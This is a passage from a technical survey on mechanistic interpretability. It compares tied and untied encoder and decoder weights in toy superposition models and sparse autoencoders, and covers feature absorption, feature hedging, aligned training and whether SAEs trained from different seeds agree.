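If only one feature is active, ReLU still removes the interference completely. The two features must have opposite signs, but their interference doesn't have to be equal. When both are active, a large R protects the first feature at the second one's expense. With values uniform between 0 and 1 and no bias, the average squared error on these inputs is

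(1 + R²)(2R − 1) / (6R³) for R ≥ 1

This is 0.333 for the symmetric solution, R = 1, and reaches its minimum of 0.309 at R = 3. An untied network can therefore do slightly better with unequal interference. The gain is tiny for sparse features, about 0.00006 per example if each is active 5% of the time. A small amount of weight decay would outweigh it, because the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling the hidden unit can achieve is 4 for R = 1 but 6.7 for R = 3.

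Weight decay also affects how many features a network represents. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that with weak decay, a toy model represented nearly all its features, but with strong decay, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues saw unequal interference in an untied network trained to compute absolute values. One neuron stored two features with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2, so one feature interfered with a strength of 4 and the other with ¼. A second neuron suppressed the affected output where the interference would have been positive. This network also had a ReLU in its hidden layer and was trained on a different task, so untying may not be the only cause.

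Features can form opposite pairs without tied weights, but they do not always do so. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained toy models with learned encoders 1,200 times and counted the runs in which two chosen features had a cosine similarity below −0.9. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when nothing stopped the features from occurring together, and in 116 of 240 when their co-occurrence was reduced the most.

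### No polygons in large untied networks

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained the toy model with separate encoder and decoder matrices and up to 8,192 equally important features. In a network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries of M were all close to 1.29, and the other entries looked like noise around zero. As the networks grew, the distribution of total interference at each output approached a bell curve, which means no small group of features dominated it. By contrast, all the interference with a feature comes from one other feature in a pair and from four others in a pentagon.

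Cowsik and colleagues also derived the least interference possible. If M is scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, then

Σ_(i≠j) M_ij² ≥ n(n − m)/m

with equality only if M is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. A regular pentagon meets this bound, with a total of 7.5. So does an artificial matrix that they constructed, whose patterns resemble a Persian rug. The trained networks had almost exactly the same loss as this matrix, which suggests that M was nearly symmetric although nothing forced it to be. The bound doesn't contradict the advantage of R = 3 for two features, because it counts all interference, while ReLU deletes the negative interference in a pair.

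Random directions can also come very close to the bound, so a network that reaches it hasn't necessarily found a special arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, generated random directions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions and found that the best linear decoder brought interference within 0.05% of the minimum. For trained networks, the loss also matters. In small networks they trained on another task, squared error produced arrangements in which even the best linear decoder left 19 to 32 times the minimum interference. Using the fourth power of the error reduced this to 1.0002 times the minimum.

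Untying may not explain the missing polygons either, since the clean shapes also disappeared in Olah and colleagues' tied networks when features were very rare. Training tied and untied versions with the same size, data and loss would test this directly.

### When reading and writing directions differ

Borobia and colleagues also give the best linear reading direction for a set of writing directions. If a feature must be read at full strength and the squared interference from all others should be as small as possible, the answer is

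g_i = (W W^T)⁻¹ w_i / h_i, with h_i = w_i^T (W W^T)⁻¹ w_i

In a tight frame, such as the triangle or pentagon, W W^T is a multiple of the identity, so the best reading direction g_i is parallel to the writing direction w_i. In an uneven arrangement, the two can differ. For example, with writing directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the best reading direction for the first feature is (1, −0.29), which is tilted 16 degrees from its writing direction, away from the other two. Reading along (1, −0.29) instead of (1, 0) reduces the squared interference from 0.36 to 0.22.

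Separate weights can also help when the reading and writing directions stay parallel, but only by changing their lengths. For a linear readout of a tight frame with unit-length directions, and features that vary independently and equally, Shi and colleagues show that the best untied decoder reduces the squared error by a factor of n/m. For the pentagon, the total squared error falls from 7.5 to 3 times the variance of one feature. The best reading directions here are the writing directions shortened by the factor m/n. A tied network could match this error by shortening all its directions.

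Some tasks can't be done with the same directions for encoding and decoding. Olah and colleagues had to untie their toy model for one such task, an asymmetric circuit. They trained the untied version to approximate ReLU(T x + v), where T was a random matrix, with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

### Which geometric claims depend on the tie

| Claim about the toy model | What it depends on |
|---|---|
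| The network can recover more features than it has dimensions | Sparsity and ReLU |
| Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions | Sparsity and ReLU |
| Two features interfere equally with each other | Tying, though weight decay or having many similar features can have the same effect |
| Features form regular polygons with exact angles | Tying or weight decay, together with suitable sparsity, equal importance and the right loss |
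| The best direction for reading a feature is the one it was written in | Evenly spread directions; tying imposes it in any arrangement |

Opposite directions are more robust than the other shapes because any invertible A keeps them opposite. But A can stretch a regular pentagon into an irregular one without changing the network's output.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* notes that a language model's inputs and outputs lie in different spaces, while the toy model uses one shared space. Normalization limits how much the angles between a language model's features can change without changing its output. RMSNorm divides by a vector's length, which rotations preserve but stretching doesn't, so if A stretches vectors, inserting it into the residual stream would generally change the output. Angles between features in the residual stream are therefore more meaningful than those in an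 untied toy model. But they show only how the features are written, so measuring how much one feature interferes with another also requires the directions that later layers use to read them.

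## What a sparse autoencoder finds when its encoder and decoder are tied

A tied SAE must detect each feature along the same direction it uses to reconstruct that feature. In the toy models, the best direction for reading a feature could differ from the direction the network used to write it, because other features overlapped with it. Separate encoder and decoder weights let an SAE correct for this overlap, but they also let it lower its sparsity penalty by misrepresenting the features. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more.

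### Two features 60 degrees apart

Suppose a model writes two features along d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. If their strengths are s1 and s2, the activation is z = s1 d1 + s2 d2. A tied latent for the first feature reads

z · d1 = s1 + 0.5 s2

so it responds at half strength when only the second feature is present. ReLU can't remove this error because it is positive. An untied latent can still write along d1 but read along (1, −0.577), which is perpendicular to d2:

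z · (1, −0.577) = s1

It picks up none of the second feature. Its encoder and decoder directions are now 30 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.866.

The correction makes the encoder direction longer than d1, so the encoder amplifies random noise by about 15%. It can also increase interference from a third feature. For example, a feature along (−0.5, 0.866) lowers the tied reading by half its strength but the untied reading by its full strength. If this third feature is as strong as the first, the untied latent does not activate even though its own feature is present.

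A tied SAE may not keep d1 and d2 as its directions. With unit-length directions and no offsets, latents along d1 and d2 reconstruct this model's activations badly, because each also responds to the other's feature. Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the activations perfectly and have a lower sparsity penalty. Training would therefore favour the perpendicular pair, although its second direction is 30 degrees away from d2.

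In practice, untied SAEs learn different encoder and decoder directions. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector summarizing the abstract of a scientific paper. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions started out parallel, but after training on computer science abstracts, their average cosine similarity was 0.57 in an SAE with 9,216 latents. The two directions tended to be slightly better aligned in latents whose decoder directions were further from those of all other latents, as one would expect if the encoder tilts to avoid interference.

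The relationship was weak, though, and a cosine of 0.57 is a large tilt. With only two features, the cosine equals the sine of the angle between the features, so a single neighbour would have to be only 35 degrees away to cause this tilt. Interference from many neighbours could together cause it, but so could the distortions described below.

### Why researchers stopped tying them

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used tied SAEs on two small Pythia models for three reasons. They expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or very similar, tying halved the memory the SAE needed, and it left no doubt about which direction to interpret. Tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream, but they saw some reductions on activations from inside the feedforward block (MLP).

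Weeks later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights to decompose the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. The encoder did not learn the transpose of the decoder. One example was a group of three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their encoder directions were similar, but less so than their decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the encoder was reducing crosstalk between related features.

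They did not run a controlled comparison for this choice, and said they were offering intuition and anecdotal evidence for their changes to the standard autoencoder. Comparing the two projects can't isolate its effect either, because they differ in other ways. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of Cunningham's co-authors, lists several of these differences, including 10 million training tokens versus 8 billion and a decoder offset that only Anthropic's SAEs had.

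The part of the model each group studied could also explain why they reached different conclusions. After a ReLU, MLP activations are never negative, so their features are more likely to overlap positively, which is the kind of interference the SAE's own ReLU can't remove. Residual stream activations can have either sign. Cunningham and colleagues' mixed results fit this explanation, but their SAEs also lacked a decoder offset, which would matter more for activations whose average is far from zero.

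Later work mostly followed Anthropic in using separate weights, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still does. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls separate weights the standard design but goes back to tied weights to save parameters. Some designs fall in between, such as *Aligned Training* (2026), which the next section covers.

### The latent that misses "short"

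In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on a word that has the feature, such as "short". A latent for the specific word carries the missing information instead.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts like "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word. In layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) But latent 6510 did not activate on "short", while latent 1085, which responds to different spellings of "short", did.

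The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for the general latent. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is convincing evidence that the model also used the latent for "short" to identify the word's first letter.

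"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate latent 6510 would not notice the problem, because nearly all of them would contain words starting with S, and the words the latent misses would not be among the examples. Such gaps would matter more in a latent meant to detect deception.

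### How separate weights make absorption possible

Let p be the direction of the general feature ("starts with S") and c the direction of the specific one ("short"). Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The specific feature occurs only together with the general one, so apart from zero the SAE sees two inputs, p and p + c. Two sets of weights reconstruct both perfectly:

| | Faithful SAE | SAE with absorption |
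|---|---|---|
| General latent reads along | p | p − c |
| General latent writes along | p | p |
| Specific latent reads along | c | 1.41 c |
| Specific latent writes along | c | 0.71 (p + c) |
| General and specific activations on p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| General and specific activations on p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

On p + c, the faithful SAE uses two latents with a total activation of 2. The absorbing SAE uses one latent with an activation of 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower for the same reconstruction. Absorption reduces the average penalty no matter how rarely the two features occur together.

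It depends on the general latent writing p while reading p − c. A tied latent that writes p also has to read p, and

p · p = p · (p + c) = 1

Its reading is the same whether or not the specific feature is present, so it can't fall silent on "short" alone.

Tying still allows some mixtures. Tied latents along 0.71 (p + c) and 0.71 (p − c) also reconstruct both inputs perfectly. Their total activation is 1.41 on either input, while the faithful latents have a total of 1 on p and 2 on p + c. If the specific feature is present in a share q of the cases where the general one is, the faithful latents' average total is 1 + q, so the mixture has the lower penalty when q is above 0.41. "Short" is a tiny share of all words that start with S, so tying should help there. It may not help when the specific feature usually accompanies the general one.

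### Tied SAEs pass the toy test

*A is for Absorption* also includes a toy model in which the true features are known, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post by the same researchers, tests several variations of it. The basic version has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an untied SAE with four latents. One feature, the general one, is present in 25% of examples, and each of the others is present in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the general one, the general feature's latent did not activate when both were present, and the rarer feature's latent activated at 1.42, almost exactly the value in the table.

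Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly between examples, its latent was sometimes weakly active on the combination. Its activation was 0.20 at a feature strength of 1 and zero at 0.75. The specific latent writes the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the general latent makes up any shortfall. A check that counts only zero activation as absorption would miss these cases.

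The specific feature doesn't have to depend completely on the general one either. In another version, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time it occurred. With a weak sparsity penalty, the general latent was still active when both features were present, but at 0.61 instead of 1. With a penalty four times as strong, it was inactive on those inputs.

Tying the weights removed absorption in the basic version, and the SAE recovered all four features. It also recovered all ten features in a version with ten features in nine dimensions, where the feature directions had pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.1. Reconstruction was no longer perfect in that version, as expected, because a tied encoder can't correct for interference. These conditions were easy for a tied SAE because the specific feature accompanied the general one only 20% of the time, well below the 41%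 at which the tied mixture has the lower loss, and because the features overlapped far less than the two in the 60-degree example.

### Why the result did not carry over to Gemma

The same researchers then trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found patterns that looked like absorption. To find out why, they changed the number of latents in the toy model, since nobody knows how many features a language model has.

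A tied SAE with eight latents for four independent features learned the four features and left the other latents unused. An untied SAE used one of its spare latents to represent two features occurring together, and turned off their individual latents whenever both were present. This lowered its sparsity penalty, even though the combination had no special meaning.

Having too few latents did cause trouble in a version with 20 perpendicular features and five latents. The features differed in strength and frequency, so a good SAE should represent the five whose absence would cause the largest error. Both tied and untied SAEs did this when the features were independent. But when two of the five could occur only if a sixth, weaker feature was also present, the tied SAE mixed part of the weaker feature into each of their latents. It also gave each of these latents a small negative part of the other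 feature, since the SAE would otherwise add too much of the weaker feature when both were present.

The negative parts also kept the latents perpendicular to each other, which is the only way for a tied SAE to avoid interference between them. Perpendicular latents were therefore not a sign of cleanly separated features here. The mixed latents' activations clustered around four values, whereas the three clean latents each had one cluster, and this difference was a clue to the mixing. The researchers added a penalty on weak activations, which separated the mixed features. In a harder version, where the general feature was one of the five that the SAE should have represented, the same penalty made the SAE drop that feature. The researchers have had little success with the method on language models, where they suspect the clusters are less distinct.

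These experiments show that tying isn't a complete remedy, but they don't establish that untied SAEs would have done better. With five latents, they compared the two designs only when the features were independent.

The first tied SAEs may already have had a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents responded to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". This could be absorption. In ordinary feature splitting, several specific latents together cover a general concept, and that could equally be the explanation here, because nothing shows that the model has a single feature for all apostrophes.

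### Why narrow SAEs mix correlated features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains a failure that occurs when an SAE has too few latents. An SAE with no latent to spare for a feature can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of that feature into the latent for a correlated feature, which the paper calls feature hedging.

The simplest case is a single tied latent with the two inputs from before. Suppose p occurs alone with probability P₁ and together with c with probability P₂. If the latent has length 1 and points at an angle θ from p towards c, the expected squared error is

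P₁ sin²θ + P₂ (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents p correctly has θ = 0 and an error of P₂. The minimum is instead at

tan 2θ = 2 P₂ / P₁

so the best latent always leans towards c. With P₁ = 0.3 and P₂ = 0.1, one of the cases that Chanin and colleagues plotted, it leans by 17 degrees and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. With the probabilities reversed, it leans by 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture. Adding a sparsity penalty made practically no difference in either case, since the latent has to be active on both inputs anyway.

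Untying the weights doesn't help with this. Because the latent is active on both inputs, ReLU never changes anything and the SAE behaves like a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit. By Baldi and Hornik's theorem, the best such autoencoder projects onto a single direction, whether or not its weights are tied. In an experiment, the general feature occurred in 25% of examples and the specific one in a fifth of those. For these frequencies, the formula gives a latent with 0.24 times as much of c as of p, and the trained SAE had a ratio of about a quarter in both its encoder and its decoder.

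Hedging can also occur when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. When the first feature made the second more likely, the latent mixed in some of the second under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the first made the second less likely, the latent mixed in a negative amount of it, even under a stronger penalty. Giving the SAE a second latent removed the mixing in both cases. When the features were independent, the decoder's offset still absorbed the average contribution of the feature that had no latent.

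For language models, Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. With δ_i as the difference in latent i's decoder direction between the two SAEs, they defined the hedging degree as the average of

‖projection of δ_i onto the new latents‖ − ‖projection of δ_i onto random latents‖

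They measured this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and for Gemma they varied the number of SAE latents from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case, the new latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the expected direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

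The example is plausible, but the measure probably overstates hedging somewhat. New latents tend to point in directions where the activations vary a lot, and random drift during training probably favours those directions too. Subtracting the projection onto random latents wouldn't remove this drift. The steep increase in narrow SAEs is harder to explain by drift.

In the encoder, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent, while absorption subtracts it. Wider SAEs have less hedging but more absorption, so changing the width alone can't reduce both. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two with matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own. The smaller groups discourage absorption but cause hedging. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the smaller group's loss a quarter of its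 normal weight nearly cancelled both effects. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight of the smaller groups' losses improved several measures, including how well a single latent could classify texts.

### Better detectors or cheaper sparsity?

Bricken and colleagues' case for untying is strongest if a model's features overlap. Working out which features are active then requires subtracting the overlap. An exact solution takes many steps, but a separate encoder can approximate it in one. Aidan Ewart, one of Cunningham's co-authors, made a similar point in the comments on *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. If features A and B never occur together but have overlapping directions, subtracting B's reading from A's removes noise. A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* called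 untied weights "a weird hack" but defended the results, arguing that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real problems and that the features from untied ones are mostly interpretable and useful.

Supporters of tying reply that sparsity is only a proxy for finding the model's features. A model surely represents common properties such as "noun", and an SAE misrepresents them if it turns off a general latent to reduce the number of active latents. Tied latents are also easier to explain, because the SAE detects each latent along the same direction that it adds back. According to Ewart, Cunningham thought that tied weights were closer to how a model's own layers extract a feature, with a simple dot product. Ewart doubted this, and the toy models give some support for that doubt, since a network's own reading and writing directions can differ.

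Another argument for tying concerns ablation. If a tied latent has a direction of length 1, no offset and a value of 5, subtracting 5 times that direction from the activation brings its value to exactly zero. But this can remove the wrong amount when features overlap. In the 60-degree example with both features at strength 1, the tied latent for the first feature has a value of 1.5, so ablating it removes 1.5 times as much as the model wrote. The untied latent has a value of 1, so ablating it removes the right amount and also brings its value to zero.

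The dispute is hard to settle from an SAE's weights because both explanations can predict the same weights. In the absorption table, the decoder directions are p and 0.71 (p + c), which are 45 degrees apart, and each latent's encoder direction is perpendicular to the other's decoder direction. An untied SAE would learn the same weights to prevent crosstalk between two genuine features 45 degrees apart. The explanations differ only in whether the model has one feature along 0.71 (p + c) or two separate features that occur together. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents are therefore ambiguous. Their encoders could be tilted to separate three similar features, or because all three latents have absorbed a general base64 feature.

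Information from outside the SAE can show whether a latent has missed a feature in a particular case. "Short" starts with S, Gemma can spell it, and a linear probe detects the letter, so a general S latent that doesn't activate on this word has failed to detect its first letter. At least some of the extra sparsity of untied SAEs therefore comes from worse detection. How much is unclear, because first letters are an unusually clean test in which every word belongs to exactly one of 26 groups. The same task could also show how often tied SAEs miss words, provided that the tied and untied SAEs have the same average number of active latents.

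One commenter suggested a check that takes less work and can be run on existing SAEs, comparing the texts that score highest along a latent's encoder direction with those that score highest along its decoder direction. For the S latent, "short" should score high along the decoder direction but not along the encoder direction. This check can flag latents that may have a gap, but correcting for crosstalk also makes the two directions differ, so a researcher would still need an independent label, such as the first letter, to tell which latents have one.

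## Partial ties between encoder and decoder

Several SAE designs fall between full tying and separate weights. A designer can fix one relation between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, make the directions equal only at the start of training, or penalize large weights so that the directions tend to stay close. With each option, the encoder can still correct for overlapping features. Some options also make SAEs trained from different random seeds agree more, which could mean that the SAEs describe the model better or only that training can reach fewer solutions.

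### The alignment score

*Aligned Training*, by Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung, assigns each latent an alignment score, the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions:

a_i = w_enc,i · w_dec,i

Suppose a latent writes its decoder direction with strength 1 and the encoder then reads that vector. Ignoring the offsets, the reading for that latent is its score, a_i. A latent with a score of 1 recovers exactly the strength it wrote, while one with a score near 0 barely responds to its own output.

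Brzozowski and Chung motivate the value 1 with an SAE that has one latent and has to reconstruct one activation x. Perfect reconstruction requires

x = (w_enc · x) w_dec

so x must be a multiple of w_dec, and substituting that multiple for x gives w_enc · w_dec = 1.

In public SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the distribution of scores peaked near 1 and near 0. In an SAE trained on a Pythia model's MLP activations, latents with higher scores tended to have a closer match in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65). The score correlated more weakly (0.32) with automatic interpretability, which measures how well a written description of a latent predicts its activations. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artifacts of training.

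A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in interpretability, so the score is a poor guide to whether a particular latent is interpretable. Some latents in the lower peak may also score low simply because training hardly changed them. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the encoder and decoder start from independent random values, every latent starts with a score near 0.

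### Fixing the score at one

Aligned training gives every latent a score of exactly 1. Instead of training the encoder direction itself, it trains a free vector v and adds the right multiple of the decoder direction:

w_enc = v + α w_dec, with α = (1 − v · w_dec) / ‖w_dec‖²

For example, if w_dec = (1, 0) and v = (0.4, −0.577), then α = 0.6 and the encoder direction is (1, −0.577).

This is the untied encoder from the 60-degree example. Its dot product with (1, 0) is 1, so aligned training allows the correction for overlap that full tying prevents. However, both latents of the absorbing SAE in the previous section also score 1, since (p − c) · p = 1 and 1.41 c · 0.71 (p + c) = 1. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out absorption, and the score can't detect it.

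The constraint is also weak because it removes only one degree of freedom per latent, out of 768 for an encoder vector in Pythia 160M, while full tying removes them all. It doesn't fix the angle between the encoder and decoder vectors, because a long encoder vector can be almost perpendicular to the decoder vector and still have a dot product of 1 with it.

Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens of text. Aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones at every size and all four sparsity settings. When trained on 500 million tokens, they also did better than published SAEs for the same Gemma layer. About 20% of latents in the smallest standard SAEs were dead (they never activated), and alignment reduced this to nearly zero. Alignment doesn't guarantee this,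 since a strongly negative encoder offset could still keep a latent from activating.

Aligned SAEs were also more consistent across seeds. For each latent in one SAE, Brzozowski and Chung found the most similar decoder direction in an SAE trained from another seed, then averaged the cosine similarities. On Gemma, with 65,000 latents, this average was higher for aligned SAEs throughout training. Part of the difference could come from aligned SAEs having fewer dead latents, because a latent that stays near its random starting direction is unlikely to have a close match.

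Results were mixed on a test of removing spurious correlations. A classifier learns to predict someone's profession from the latents, using training data in which profession correlates with gender. The researcher then sets the gender latents to zero and checks whether the classifier does better on balanced data. Aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better when an average of about 110 or fewer latents were active per input, and aligned SAEs did better by a growing margin above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma result suggests the opposite, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective.

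In SAEs with 16,384 latents on both models, full tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse, while aligned training improved both. A tied SAE with directions of length 1 also has an alignment score of 1 for every latent, so the score alone can't explain the better reconstruction. The freedom to tilt the encoder must matter, whether the SAE uses it to correct for overlap or to absorb general features.

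### A shared start and a shared encoder

Tied initialization is a milder form of tying that constrains the weights only at the start of training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialized each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be parallel, then let them diverge. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. They combined tied initialization with an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead. Tied initialization also substantially reduced reconstruction error in tests on GPT-2 Small, probably because a latent with independent random directions at first responds to inputs that its decoder direction doesn't help reconstruct.

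The method is still common. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) lists it among the default settings of SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks.

Tied initialization doesn't force the encoder and decoder directions to stay together, and in O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs they drifted well apart. However, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that after 10% of an SAE's training, most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting values. The SAE's explained variance was already 0.82 by then, compared with 0.86 at the end. If encoder directions move as little, a high alignment score in an SAE with tied initialization could partly reflect that initialization.

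Gated SAEs share weights within the encoder instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced them because the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate how strongly features are present. For example, if a latent should have a value of 1 and the penalty's weight is also 1, the loss when the latent's value is a is (1 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = ½.

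A gated SAE splits the encoder's work into two parts. A gate decides whether each latent is active, a second part estimates how active, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Both parts use the same encoder directions:

w_mag = e^r w_gate

where r is a learned number for each latent, so the two vectors can differ in length but not in direction. Each part also has its own offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested separate directions on the MLP activations of a one-layer model. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction became slightly worse, although the SAE had 50% more parameters. In this case, sharing cost nothing because both parts were looking for the same feature.

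In typical settings, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction. Correcting only the activation strengths in a standard SAE, with its directions frozen, gave a small part of this improvement. The rest apparently came from learning different directions. Since the decoder remained separate from the encoder, these results don't show whether the two should match.

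### Penalizing large weights

Weight regularization adds a penalty on squared weights to an SAE's loss. In a linear autoencoder, the same penalty makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder. In an SAE, it pushes the encoder toward that transpose without forcing the two to match. If a decoder direction has length 1, the shortest encoder direction with an alignment score of 1 is the decoder direction itself. The corrected encoder in the 60-degree example has a squared length of 1.33, compared with 1 for the tied one, so the SAE can still correct for overlap, but doing so increases the penalty.

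Jedryszek and Crook first tried the penalty on images of handwritten digits. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of a single latent in an SAE trained from another seed. Without a penalty, no latents met this criterion. Tied initialization and decoder directions of fixed length raised the share to 1.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 22.5% of the latents still alive. Under a looser criterion that required only one close match, the penalty instead lowered the share from 48% to 43% of all latents.

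They then trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with tied initialization and fixed-length decoder directions throughout. In the steering test, a language model judged whether amplifying a latent moved the text towards the latent's description. These are the results for SAEs with 40 active latents per input, except that the shared percentages summarize four sparsity levels:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
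| Latents still alive | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live latents shared across seeds | under 2% | about 35% |
| Valid descriptions, out of 300 sampled latents | 300 | 185 |
| Successful steering attempts, latents with valid descriptions | 6.3% | 13.0% |

The number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (about 35% of 1,699). The steering rates exclude the 115 latents without a valid description. Counting each of these as three failed attempts lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

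The penalty removed about 90% of the latents, which could explain most of its effect. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of latents across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features. They propose comparing the two designs with the same number of live latents, but have not yet done so.

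### Do dictionaries that agree describe the model better?

A constraint on the decoder can by itself make training runs agree, whatever the model represents. For example, runs that all started with the same decoder and never changed it would agree perfectly. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a less extreme case in archetypal SAEs, which build their decoder directions from weighted averages of fixed points in the data. Earlier work had reported high agreement between runs that all started with the same decoder. With different random starts, the average cosine distance between two runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, reached 0.17.

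Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend tracking the distance between runs during training. If runs start far apart and grow closer, the data must be causing them to reach similar solutions. Aligned training passes this test, but the weight regularization results cover only fully trained SAEs.

SAEs trained from different seeds can all learn the same wrong features. Absorption lowers the loss, so each run can end up with the same general latent and the same gaps in it.

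In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that agreement between runs is still useful. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs with latents that reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. But the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces. Several sets of directions can describe such a subspace about equally well, and a constraint could make every run learn the same set even if it is not the one the model uses.

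Standard quality measures can't settle this. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on automatic interpretability (0.88 against 0.90) and slightly better at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

A better test would use artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with some features much more common than others. Of four SAE designs, three recovered 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features in this data occurred independently, so a test of partial ties would also need features that occur only when another feature does.

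Researchers could train free, aligned, regularized and fully tied SAEs on such data, using several seeds and the same number of live latents for each design. They should compare activations as well as decoder directions, because *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that the two comparisons can give different answers about whether latents match. If a constraint increases both agreement across seeds and the share of true features recovered, it makes the dictionary more accurate. If only agreement rises, the constraint has narrowed the choice of solutions without improving accuracy. For a real language model, the first-letter task could replace the known features.

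## Internal states of models that reuse layers

A layer in a looped transformer computes the same function in every loop, but its input changes, so its output can change. Training and the rest of the design affect whether the states converge and whether a layer keeps the same role across loops.

### Whole-stack loops and looped cores

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer and to ALBERT (2020), whose developers tried sharing the attention blocks, the feedforward blocks or both across layers, as Le and colleagues describe. Looped language models now usually repeat a block of several layers:

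| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops during training | Input re-fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no |
| Huginn 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | yes |
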